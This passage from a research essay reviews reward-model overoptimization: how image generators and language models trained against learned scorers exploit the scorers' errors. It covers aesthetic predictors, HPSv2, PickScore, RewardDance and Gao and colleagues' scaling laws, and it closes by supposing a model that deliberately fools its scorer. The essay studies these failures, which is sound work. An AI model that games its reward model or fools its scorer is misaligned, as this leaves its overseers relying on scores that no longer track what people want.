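Some of this damage would happen even if the predictor measured beauty perfectly. The pretrained generator starts out following prompts, but the predictor scores images without using the prompt, so the aesthetic score doesn't reward the generator for continuing to follow it. Falling ImageReward scores partly reflect this problem, which developers can address by using a scorer that takes the prompt as input.

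Loss of diversity has a different cause. A generator's average score is highest when every output gets the top score, so if one image scores higher than all others, the optimum is to produce only that image. This holds for any scorer, including a perfect one. A person's favourite painting may deserve the top score, but a generator that makes only that painting is of little use.

Clark and colleagues tried two ways of restoring variety. They first added dropout to the aesthetic predictor, at rates as high as 0.95, but the images still collapsed. Dropout probably failed because the published head has no working nonlinearities. Without them, randomly dropping values and rescaling the rest leaves the average score unchanged, and the gradient becomes noisier but points the same way on average. They also rewarded the generator for making the images in a batch differ from one another, which increased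 diversity but lowered the aesthetic score and could produce overly stylized pictures.

Kang and colleagues found that DDPO lost diversity quickly even though its aesthetic score stayed well below those of the gradient methods. This fits better with a loss caused by maximizing an average score and made worse by training methods that tend to settle on one kind of image. If exploiting the predictor's errors were the main cause, we would expect diversity to fall later, at higher scores.

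Only the predictor's own errors bear directly on the claim about learned values. In these cases, the predictor gives a high score to an image that people dislike, regardless of the prompt or how many similar images the generator has already made. Neglect of the prompt and loss of variety can turn a set of animal pictures into one beautiful landscape, but they can't explain why the final picture is ugly.

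The abstract textures in Kang and colleagues' checkpoints are therefore the most telling evidence. The predictor gave low scores to the abstract paintings that Taylor and colleagues tested, but a generator trained against the same family of predictor drifted towards abstract textures as its score rose. The generator's predictor seems to have greatly overrated images unlike those it was trained on. This evidence is only suggestive, because it was the researchers who judged that the textures look bad, and some people may like them.

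A less ambiguous example uses a different scorer, an ImageNet classifier. Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to train Stable Diffusion to draw a bear, dog or mouse that the classifier would label as a cat. The trained generator left the animals' shapes mostly unchanged and gave them cat-like textures. A mouse with cat fur is clearly not a cat, so recognizing the classifier's error doesn't require a survey, and the error was found by training an ordinary image generator.

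We can't tell precisely from the reported measures how much of the damage to aesthetic images comes from scorer error. LPIPS measures variety, not whether a picture looks good. ImageReward depends on both the image's match to the prompt and its quality, so the 0.71 drop for DRaFT in Lee and colleagues' table could come from either. Up to the checkpoints where researchers usually stop, neglect of the prompt and loss of variety seem enough to explain most of what they report. Scorer error probably accounts for a larger share later, when the animals are no longer recognizable, but even then the evidence is only a handful of pictures.

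A cleaner test would ask people to rate how much they like images from several stages of training, with each image shown alone and without its prompt. Prompt neglect and repetition would then have little effect on the ratings, so a fall in them would suggest errors in the predictor itself.

### The same optimizer against larger scorers

Clark and colleagues also ran DRaFT against HPSv2 and PickScore. Both start from OpenCLIP-H, which is larger than the CLIP model behind LAION's predictor.

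| | LAION's predictor | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | CLIP ViT-L/14, frozen | OpenCLIP-H, fine-tuned | OpenCLIP-H, fine-tuned |
| Takes the prompt | no | yes | yes |
| Human judgements | ratings of single images | choices between two images for a prompt, from many kinds of generators | choices by web-app users between images from diffusion models |
| Result of heavy optimization | near-identical high-scoring images | less diverse, less photorealistic images | less diverse, less photorealistic images |

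In one comparison, Clark and colleagues trained generators on the same 45 animal prompts with each of the three scorers. The pictures looked quite different depending on the scorer, and those from HPSv2 training generally had brighter colours and were less realistic. Clark and colleagues describe the generators trained longer against HPSv2 and PickScore as overfit to their scorers.

PickScore and HPSv2 take the prompt as input, and this did help the generator follow prompts. After training on a mixture of all three scorers, with these two providing most of the reward, the generator almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, compared with less than half the time before training. But it also made detailed images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. The aesthetic predictor neglects the prompt because it doesn't receive it, but that can't be the cause here, since PickScore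 and HPSv2 do. They had apparently learned that people prefer detail, and rewarded it even where it was wrong.

The scores also rose far above the usual range. On the HPSv2 benchmark, eight generators that hadn't trained against HPSv2 averaged between 0.236 and 0.279, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 0.270. Training against HPSv2 with the best version of DRaFT raised Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.354, a gain about twice the spread among the eight. When Clark and colleagues trained the same generator against PickScore instead, its HPSv2 score rose only to 0.287, about a fifth as much. Part of the difference may be real improvement that PickScore doesn't reward, but a gap would also be expected if much of the HPSv2 gain is specific to HPSv2. Even the fifth that PickScore training reproduced is hard to interpret, because the two scorers have the same backbone and could share some errors.

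This comparison is evidence that optimization can damage images even when the scorer uses the prompt and has no frozen CLIP backbone. It can't show whether a larger scorer reduces the damage, because the backbone's size, its training, the kind of human judgement and the use of the prompt all change at once. The runs also differ in length and prompts. A large run against HPSv2 or PickScore used 160,000 images (10,000 updates of 16), compared with 8,000 images in a small run, and had far more varied prompts. More training gives exploits more time to appear, while varied prompts may make it harder for one exploit to work on all of them.

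Clark and colleagues recovered some quality by multiplying the trained LoRA weights by a number below 1, which moves the generator part of the way back to the original. This worked better than stopping early or penalizing KL divergence, judged by how well the gains on HPSv2 carried over to PickScore. For samples from the mixture of scorers, they used a factor of 0.75. This is a sensible fix for an image tool, but someone has to compare the results and choose the factor.

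### Gradients and sampling

A score is a single number, while a gradient shows how the score would respond to a small change in every part of the input. CLIP models that take images 224 pixels on a side receive 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, counting the three colour channels. Suppose that a tiny change of size ε in any of them raises or lowers the score by εm, depending on the sign of the change. Someone with the gradient can choose every sign correctly and gain

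150,528 · εm.

Changes with random signs mostly cancel out, so the score typically changes by √150,528 · εm, or about 388 εm. The best of 1,000 random attempts would gain about 3.2 times that. A single gradient step therefore gains about 120 times as much as best-of-1,000 sampling, without changing any pixel by more. The calculation assumes that the score responds linearly and equally to every input value, which isn't true of real networks, but it shows why imperceptible changes can add up. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) cites earlier work in which small, targeted changes to pixels fooled CLIP.

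DRaFT has less freedom than this because it can't edit pixels directly. It changes weights that the generator uses for every prompt and every starting noise, so an exploit has to work on many images and be something the generation process can produce. DRaFT still raised the aesthetic score far faster than DDPO. Gradients don't always lead to exploits, though. Soft Q-function fine-tuning also uses them, but it kept its images recognisable by staying close to the original generator.

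Developers usually optimize against text reward models by sampling, because words are discrete and a gradient can't alter one slightly. The language model writes complete answers, the reward model scores them, and developers either keep the best or make the high-scoring ones more likely, much as DDPO does with images. Experiments with DRaFT optimize against a scorer harder than developers normally optimize against a text reward model in the same number of steps, so they may exaggerate how soon a text reward model would fail. They are better evidence of which errors exist than of how quickly an ordinary search would find them. DDPO's slower rise in score is the closer comparison for text.

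### Optimizing at several resolutions

The simplest search uses no generator. It starts with an arbitrary image and changes the pixels to raise the score. With CLIP, this typically produces something like coloured static, which matches the target almost perfectly by CLIP's measure but means nothing to a person. This result does not establish that the best inputs for such a network are empty of content.

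Fort and Whitaker showed that much of this comes from how the search represents the image. Instead of adjusting the pixels directly, they build the picture from colour grids at many resolutions, from 1 × 1 up to 224 × 224:

image = ½ + ½ tanh(Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ)).

Pᵣ is the r × r grid, the resizing stretches it to full size, and tanh keeps the pixel values within range. The method adjusts all the grids at once, for 100 steps, to bring the image's CLIP embedding closer to that of a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". The result looks like an erupting volcano, even though the method uses no diffusion model or GAN. The balance of coarse and fine detail in the images is also close to that of natural photographs.

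The effect comes from how the gradient spreads over the grids. The 1 × 1 grid has one value per colour channel, which controls all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of theirs. If darkening most pixels would raise the score, their gradients add up and the whole image quickly darkens. If the best change is a fine pattern that raises one pixel and lowers the next, the gradients cancel out and the coarse grids barely change. Broad shapes therefore form much faster than static.

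Fort and Whitaker's method can still represent any image, because the finest grid can do so by itself. The highest-scoring image under CLIP is therefore the same as before, but the search reaches different high-scoring images first. Static and a recognisable volcano can both score well, and earlier experiments produced static partly because they searched pixel by pixel. If static scores higher, a long enough search could still end up there.

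The grids weren't enough on their own, so each step also used 32 copies of the image with random shifts and added noise. A pattern therefore had to score well in slightly different positions. Fort and Whitaker also averaged over three CLIP models, but found that this helped only marginally and that one was enough. With the shifts, noise and three models and no grids, the pictures had some structure but were still incoherent.

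Their target was a text description rather than LAION's aesthetic direction, but the calculation is nearly the same because both scores depend on the angle between an image's embedding and a fixed direction. Replacing the text's embedding with the predictor's w, and using the matching CLIP model, would show what kinds of images the aesthetic predictor scores highly when neither a generator's biases nor pixel-level noise affects the result. People could then judge those images directly.

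Even the natural-looking pictures needed manual corrections. CLIP gives a high score to an image that spells out the description, so Fort and Whitaker subtracted from the score a multiple of the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to keep text out of their pictures. They did the same with "multiple exposure" to stop several images from overlapping in one frame. In both cases a person had to recognise the problem and find a phrase that described it.

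## How reward-model size changes overoptimization

Gao and colleagues isolated the effect of reward-model size for text by changing only the size. They trained reward models of different sizes on the same data, optimized the same language model against each one, and recorded how far they could optimize it before its answers got worse.

### The two scaling laws

The language model was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions. It wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of prompts, and the 6-billion-parameter gold model labeled the better answer in each pair. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

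The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team also trained two smaller ones but left them out of the analysis because they predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues then optimized the language model against each proxy, both by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning. They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. They set the scale so that the original model scores 0 on average and the gold scores have a variance of 1. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell, and two formulas fit the curves well:

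best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each proxy. (This β is unrelated to the β that set the strength of a generative prior in earlier formulas.) Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and β describes how fast further optimization reduces the gain. As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly, approximately with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For best-of-n, α also changed with size. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for all the proxies, so size affected only β.

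Gao and colleagues did not derive these formulas from theory; they tried several shapes and kept the ones that fit. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails for very small amounts of optimization, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

### Where the gold reward peaks

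For best-of-n, the peak is where the slope of R is zero:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/2β.

Putting this back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

R = (α/2β)(α − α/2) = α²/4β.

(A figure caption in the paper gives the maximum gold score as α/2β, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Some made-up numbers illustrate how much β matters. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25. With β = 0.1, the peak doubles to 2.5 and moves to d = 5, a KL divergence of 25. The gold reward falls back to zero at d = α/β, so at d = 5, where the better proxy peaks, the worse proxy (β = 0.2) has lost all its gains.

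The difference is even bigger when we count samples. Best-of-n needs about 1,400 samples per prompt to reach a KL divergence of 6.25 and about 200 billion to reach 25, so nobody would overoptimize the better proxy this way. A developer who only uses best-of-n could reasonably conclude that a good enough scorer has no overoptimization problem.

Reinforcement learning can go much further. In its formula, the gold reward peaks at βd, where log d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is about 1.4, at d ≈ 2.7. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to about 1.8 and moves it to d ≈ 4.5. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. In this example, reducing β by a fifth would therefore let a developer train about 65% longer before the gold reward started to fall.

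Both formulas have a peak for any positive β, after which the gold reward falls without limit. So within the range Gao and colleagues tested, larger proxies raised and delayed the peak but didn't eliminate it.

The series stops at 3 billion parameters, so we can't tell from the trend whether still larger proxies would overoptimize. If β keeps dropping by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size, it has to reach zero at some finite size, and the formulas would then predict no overoptimization. If β levels off above zero, there is a peak at every size, as premise 3 requires.

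### What β measures

Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the proxy's errors on outputs unlike its training data. For example, if the longer answer is always better in the training comparisons, the proxy learns to reward length. Optimization then makes answers longer than any in the training data, and the proxy keeps rewarding extra words after they stop helping. On this reading, β falls because larger reward models extrapolate better.

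This is close to the property that premise 2 requires, namely large overestimates that ordinary test data don't reveal. It's good evidence both that the property isn't peculiar to image scorers and that it weakens as reward models get larger.

But the gold standard is a GPT-3-style reward model too, and the largest proxy is half its size. A larger proxy may match the gold model better partly because the two share the same errors. If so, β would fall more slowly as proxies grow when measured against human judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between reward models could limit how well their results transfer.

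One of Gao and colleagues' sample questions shows how far the gold model's scores can be from a person's judgment. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a proxy with 12 million parameters picked the best answer. From 10 answers it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it picked one about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and this drop looks like textbook overoptimization. From 30,000 it picked a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, which scored 0.55, higher than the right answer. Single questions are noisy, as Gao and colleagues say, and averages over many questions are much smoother, but those averages still rely on the gold model that scored the pothole above the sponge.

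### Where an aesthetic predictor falls on this scale

LAION's aesthetic predictor is a 769-parameter head on top of CLIP's image encoder, which has 304 million parameters. The head is far smaller than any proxy reward model tested in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", but the encoder is well within the tested range. It is about a hundred times larger than the smallest proxy and a tenth the size of the largest.

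Counting only the head's parameters seems wrong to me. Gao and colleagues' proxies also end in a small head, so by that rule their 3-billion-parameter proxy would have only a few thousand parameters. Their tiny models failed because they had to process the text as well as score it with fewer than 3 million parameters, whereas LAION's head starts from features computed by a much larger network.

Counting the whole backbone overstates the predictor's effective size, though, because LAION left the backbone frozen. LAION's training could only change the weight given to a misleading feature, whereas fine-tuning can change the feature itself. For instance, the predictor couldn't learn that golden light is attractive in a landscape but irrelevant in an abstract texture unless CLIP already had a feature for that combination.

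Training on human ratings could adjust only 769 of the predictor's parameters, but a gradient method like DRaFT backpropagates the score through all 304 million, so it can exploit an error anywhere in the encoder. I would treat the predictor as a medium-sized reward model for scoring ordinary photographs, but it probably resists optimization only as well as a smaller one, and nobody has measured how much smaller.

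Parameter counts are only a rough guide to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. Also, 300 million parameters in an image model may not be equivalent to 300 million in a text model. A direct test would be to train linear heads on frozen CLIP models of several sizes, using the same ratings, and then optimize the same generator against each one.

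### Image scorers from 1 to 26 billion parameters

For their RewardDance experiments, Wu and colleagues built image scorers in five widely varying sizes from InternVL, a family of vision-language models. They used each scorer to train two image generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0, with ReFL, a method that follows the scorer's gradient, as DRaFT does. They also tried a search during generation that leaves Seedream's weights unchanged.

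For the alignment scores below, people checked whether images for 240 prompts contained the key elements described. The maximum score is 100. Accuracy is how often the scorer's preference between two images matched the human choice. The in-domain test used 2,500 held-out pairs from the scorer's own dataset, and the out-of-domain test used more than 4,000 pairs from other public datasets.

| | No scorer | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 26B |
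|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain accuracy (%) | – | 64.7 | 69.4 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| Out-of-domain accuracy (%) | – | 69.1 | 69.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 80.9 |
| FLUX alignment after training | 67.0 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Seedream alignment after training | 74.1 | 74.9 | 75.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 84.8 |
| Seedream alignment with search only | 74.1 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 80.5 |

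Larger scorers clearly helped both generators. The 1B scorer produced more than half of FLUX's improvement but almost none of Seedream's, which gained nearly ten points from a larger scorer. The results for video look similar. Wu and colleagues had people compare clips from the trained and original generators, then subtracted the share of the trained generator's clips judged worse from the share judged better. For text-to-video, this difference rose from 28 points with the 1B scorer to 49 with the 26B one.

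Accuracy doesn't track these gains very closely. The 4B scorer is less accurate than the 2B one on in-domain pairs, yet Seedream did much better with the 4B scorer. Out-of-domain accuracy is the same at 4B and 8B, while Seedream's alignment rises by two points. Wu and colleagues think out-of-domain accuracy is the better guide to a scorer's usefulness, which is plausible, since a generator in training soon produces images unlike the scorer's own data. The table has one figure per size and no error bars, so I wouldn't read much into the small reversals.

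The design of the scorer also made a difference. Most earlier image scorers use regression, in which a head outputs a number, and so does HPSv3, a more recent scorer built on a vision-language model. Wu and colleagues instead use the probability of the word "yes" as the score. They compared the two designs at 2 billion parameters by plotting the rewards during training. The regression scorer's rewards varied less and grew less steadily.

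The three scorer designs were compared on final alignment only at 8 billion parameters. At that size, FLUX reached 70.8 with regression, 71.6 with the "yes" probability for a single image, and 73.0 when the scorer compared each image with a reference. The 8B regression scorer therefore helped FLUX about as much as the 1B version of the comparing scorer, which reached 70.7. Seedream reached 80.7, 81.0 and 81.6 with the same three designs, and for Seedream the scorer's size mattered far more than its design.

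Training the scorer to explain its choices added another two points for Seedream, from 81.6 to 83.6. Going from 8 to 26 billion parameters added 3.2 points.

### Reward variance as a sign of exploitation

Wu and colleagues claim that large scorers resist exploitation. They base this on the variation in rewards late in training, which almost disappeared with the 1B and 2B scorers but stayed high with the 26B scorer. They take low variation as a sign that the generator has collapsed into making uniform, high-scoring images, and high variation as a sign that it is still exploring.

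I don't think this supports the claim, because exploitation depends on whether the scores are right, which their variance doesn't show. The reward here is a probability, so it can't go above 1. If a small scorer gives 0.99 to nearly everything the generator makes, the variance is close to zero whether the images are good or ruined. If the generator had found an exploit for half of its prompts, the scores would vary a lot.

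Wu and colleagues also report human ratings only for the finished generators, and even the 1B scorer improved both of them. Gold reward doesn't decline at any size, so we can't locate a peak. These results could mean that a larger scorer has a smaller β, or just that it gives faster gains at the start.

The ratings also measure whether the image matches the prompt. Details such as whether a dog has white ears can be checked, and a larger network plausibly gets them right more often. Wu and colleagues leave aesthetics to future work, which limits how far their results apply to LAION's predictor, since it scores aesthetics rather than prompt match.

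Two other groups read variance the other way round. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, trained scorers for generated video and blame overoptimization partly on *high* variance. Their training method makes a group of videos for each prompt and turns each video's reward r into an "advantage", which determines how strongly the generator learns from it:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

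If the scorer gives very different rewards to videos that are about equally good, the highest-scoring ones get large advantages, and the generator learns whatever quirk raised their scores. To prevent this, Lian and colleagues added pairs of acceptable videos to the scorer's training data and trained it to give both videos in a pair the same score. The scorer's accuracy barely changed, from 77.6% to 78.3%, but the generator trained against it scored 0.900 instead of 0.869 on an outside test of how realistic the people in its videos look.

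Their formula suggests that the cause is one video's reward standing apart from the others, not the overall spread, which cancels out when dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of seven where six videos have the same reward and the seventh has a higher one, the seventh has an advantage of √6, or about 2.4, no matter how small its lead is.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, treat a gradual fall in reward variance as healthy because it accompanied steady improvement on held-out tests. Their scorer writes a critique of an image before grading it. They also tracked two scorers that output only numbers. EditReward's rewards stayed highly variable and made training unstable, while MultiReward's hardly varied because it couldn't tell a strong generator's images apart. Low variance can therefore mean that the generator has become reliably good, that it has collapsed,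 or that the scorer can't distinguish between its images, and someone has to look at the images to find out which.

### Diminishing returns

Lian and colleagues also compared scorers of three sizes, using a newer version of InternVL and about 250,000 videos that annotators marked as pass or fail. Below, out-of-domain accuracy means accuracy on videos from other companies' generators. The margin is the average gap between the scores of good and bad videos.

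| | 1B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical realism: in-domain accuracy (%) | 76.3 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Physical realism: out-of-domain accuracy (%) | 77.7 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| Physical realism: out-of-domain margin | 2.95 | 5.51 | 5.19 |
| Match to prompt: in-domain accuracy (%) | 77.5 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Match to prompt: out-of-domain accuracy (%) | 58.5 | 63.5 | 65.3 |
| Match to prompt: out-of-domain margin | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

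They conclude that returns diminish after 8 billion parameters, and suggest that the 14B scorer needed more data and was beginning to overfit.

That is only partly convincing. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters is three doublings, while going from 8 to 14 billion is only about 0.8 of one, so the second step should bring a smaller gain anyway. Per doubling, the gain in out-of-domain accuracy shrinks from about 1.3 points to about 0.35 for physical realism, but rises slightly, from about 1.7 points to about 2.3, for the match to the prompt. The drop in the margins is better evidence of a limit, since it appears in both tasks. But Lian and colleagues never trained a video generator against scorers of different sizes, so we don't know whether the 14B scorer would have been easier or harder to exploit.

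Lian and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Wu and colleagues, whose big jump in accuracy came between 8 and 26 billion parameters, mostly beyond the range the former tested. The two groups also used different data, and one scored videos while the other scored images. We can conclude at most that increasing model size doesn't help at a steady rate across projects.

A smaller scorer can also beat a larger one. Wang and colleagues trained three image generators against three different scorers and tested the results on UniGenBench++, a benchmark of how well images follow detailed prompts:

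| Scorer used in training | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.97 | 60.71 | 78.36 |
| MultiReward, which outputs only a number | 60.12 | 62.55 | 75.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, a general vision-language model | 66.53 | 66.71 | 80.17 |
| RationalRewards, 8B, trained on human preferences | 70.34 | 70.56 | 82.60 |

The 8B scorer beat a general 32B model in every comparison. The two were almost equally accurate on one test of human preferences between generated images, at 64.2% and 64.1%, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues think the general model's scores were too erratic, since it could give quite different scores to two images of similar quality. Size still played a part, because the 8B scorer learned to write its critiques from examples the 32B model had produced.

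In the MultiReward row, two of the three generators ended up worse than before training, whereas the RewardDance results show no such loss. Wang and colleagues also show images that visibly deteriorate during training against scorers of this kind, even as the reward keeps climbing.

### The size of the model being optimized

So far only the scorer has grown, but in the argument about human values, the system that searches for high scores grows too. A more capable system might find the scorer's errors sooner.

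Gao and colleagues expected that too, but didn't find it. They optimized language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter proxy, then repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold reward and had less to gain. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. One explanation they offer is that this kind of training mostly reweights the answers a model would already give. A larger model would then have better answers to choose from, but be no better at finding the proxy's weak spots.

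This result comes from only two sizes, and other work points in the opposite direction. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews the evidence and compares this result with an earlier finding that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards, reaching a higher proxy reward but a lower true one. It also warns that parameter count is an ambiguous measure of capability, because the amount of training data matters too.

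Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a strong effect of size in methods that have no separate reward model. The best known of these methods is DPO (Direct Preference Optimization). It trains a language model directly on human comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The model then contains its own reward, which for an answer y is proportional to

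log(q(y)/p(y)),

with q for the trained model and p for the original, as in the KL divergence.

The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare their summaries with ones written by people. The 1B model overoptimized almost immediately with all three training methods. The 6.9B model overoptimized less, and with one method, IPO, it showed little or no decline. Models that were allowed to move far from the original model during training typically did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse.

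In DPO a larger model is both a larger generator and a larger scorer, so these runs can't show which caused the improvement. If Gao and colleagues are right that the generator's size hardly matters, the improvement must come from the larger scorer.

Rafailov and colleagues also have some evidence on why. They measured how well a summary's length predicted the model's own reward for it, and found a much stronger relationship in the 1B model than in the larger ones. Small models apparently rely on simple features such as length, which are easy to push beyond the range where they are informative. Gao and colleagues used the same failure to explain β.

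Wu and colleagues found that a larger image generator made better use of a larger scorer. When they replaced the 8B scorer with the 26B one, the full Seedream model gained 3.2 points of alignment, while a version about a fifth of its size gained only 1.8. Gao and colleagues found that the larger model gained less from optimization, but they measured the gain from a fixed scorer rather than the gain from upgrading it.

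*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of the two sizes. It reports results for 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and thinking mode (on or off). The policy is the model being trained, and the judge is the scorer. A regression with a separate term for each size associates both larger policies and larger judges with better results. The results are Elo ratings, calculated from many pairwise contests in which a learned evaluator chose the winner.

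The evidence is thin, as stated in the paper. The regression fits six coefficients to 16 points, there are no repeated runs, and the evaluator that rated the results also picked the checkpoints. The ratings cover only each run's best checkpoints, so they measure peak quality but not how quickly quality fell afterwards.

None of these experiments tests a model that understands it is being scored and tries to fool the scorer. Gao and colleagues say that their models couldn't do this, and that their scaling laws may not hold for models that can. In their experiments, the optimized model found the proxy's errors by trial and error, and the proxy's size determined how long that took. A model that could work out where the errors were likely to be might find them with far less optimization. Their measured β would then overstate how much a larger scorer improves safety.

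## How the amount of training data changes overoptimization

Schuhmann's figures for the training data of LAION's version 2 predictor add up to about 441,000 rated images. Gao and colleagues trained each proxy in their size experiments on 90,000 comparisons, and Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias used up to 300,000 in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Some text reward models have had far more data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained on 15 million pairs of answers from an online forum. Still, a shortage of ratings looks like a poor explanation for the bad images from generators trained against LAION's predictor.

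By a rough calculation, more ratings of the same kind would barely change the scores of ordinary photographs. In a linear regression, the extra error from having a limited number of examples is on average about the noise variance times the number of weights, divided by the number of examples. With 769 weights and 441,000 examples, that is less than 0.2% of the noise variance. But this is an average over images like those in the training set. Those images probably hardly vary along some directions in CLIP's embedding space, so the ratings determine the weights poorly there. A generator can move its images along those directions during training.

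### Ratings and comparisons

The ratio of 441,000 ratings to 90,000 comparisons doesn't measure how much information each dataset holds relative to the other, because a rating on a ten-point scale carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, while a comparison carries at most one.

Many of LAION's labels are also averages. Taylor and colleagues count almost 54 million votes from AVA's contest members, but only about 215,000 ratings for the AI-generated images and logos combined. *NIMA* (2017), which describes a neural network for assessing images, reports that the votes for roughly half of the AVA photographs have a standard deviation above 1.4 points. If a photograph has 210 votes with a standard deviation of 1.4, its average is uncertain by only about 1.4/√210, or 0.1 points. A logo with a single rating has no other ratings to offset an unusually harsh volunteer's score.

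Averaging also hides disagreement. A photograph that everyone rates 5 gets the same label as one that half the voters rate 2 and half rate 8. Taylor and colleagues point out that the photographs that divided AVA's voters tended to be unconventional, for instance in their photographic technique.

Human ratings can be less informative than direct comparisons, even though two ratings can be turned into a comparison by checking which is higher. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks with 100 online workers each. Some workers answered with numbers, and others picked the larger of two items. In every task, the direct comparisons were faster and contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from the numbers. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 6% for direct comparisons and 18% for derived ones. For advertising taglines, they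 were 29% and 31%, though taglines have no right answer, so an error there means that workers disagreed. Taste in images is probably closer to the taglines, so LAION may not have lost much by asking for ratings.

The missing context seems more serious. When two responses answer the same prompt, people choose between them mainly by how well each one does the job. LAION's scores came without the prompts, the contest themes or any reasons, so a low score for a gloomy photograph could mean that the lighting was poor or that voters disliked the theme. Ordinary comparisons also lack reasons, but a shared prompt rules out some explanations.

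The two kinds of data also cover different outputs. Gao and colleagues took their pairs from the language model they later optimized. Only about a third of LAION's images came from any generator, and volunteers made those without optimizing against a scorer. A predictor can learn from the photographs which sunsets people prefer, but they contain no examples of the mistakes image generators make.

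### More comparisons, later overoptimization

Gao and colleagues kept the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of training comparisons. For best-of-n, they also tried every combination of model size and dataset size. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. But α and β, the constants in their scaling laws, changed less regularly with data than with model size, and Gao and colleagues gave no formula for how they depend on data.

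Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Above that threshold, larger models mostly improved faster, but they didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to reach it. Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts some of their other, unpublished results, so the threshold may be specific to their setup.

One possible explanation was that 2,000 comparisons gave the models too few training steps. To test this, models trained on the same 2,000 comparisons four times were compared with models trained once on 8,000. Guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 gave 0.655. The repeated passes didn't raise the gold reward, so the models needed new comparisons rather than more training steps.

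"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" plots each proxy's loss on held-out comparisons against the gold reward after best-of-1,000 sampling, and finds weak evidence that equally accurate proxies are equally robust. If the relationship holds, data and model size are interchangeable as long as they reduce the loss by the same amount, and a developer could estimate a scorer's robustness from its held-out loss without optimizing against it. But best-of-1,000 is fairly weak optimization, and the gold rewards of two proxies that match at that point could still peak at different amounts of optimization. The RewardDance image scorers give another reason for doubt, since their accuracy only loosely predicted how much they helped a generator.

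### The square-root-logarithm law

Aouad and colleagues derived a formula for the effect of data from a simple model of selection. The model has a huge list of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is suitable with probability p. The dataset consists of M pairs of responses, with a label for the better response in each. Whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the rewards nor which responses will suit the next prompt.

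The original model picks a suitable response without any information about rewards, so it gets μ on average. The optimized model sees the labels before it picks, but its KL divergence from the original can't exceed a budget K. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain over μ satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M pairs contain at most 2M different responses. If each response has probability p of suiting a new prompt, then on average at most 2pM of them do. So p measures how much the comparisons made for some prompts carry over to others. With p = 0.01, an average of one compared response in a hundred suits a new prompt.

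The proof has two steps, one for each term in the minimum. The first ignores the data and uses only the KL budget. Under the original model, the reward R of the chosen response is normally distributed, so the average of exp(t(R − μ)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for any positive t. A standard inequality says that a quantity's average under the optimized model is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under the original. For the quantity t(R − μ), this gives

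t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side smallest, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

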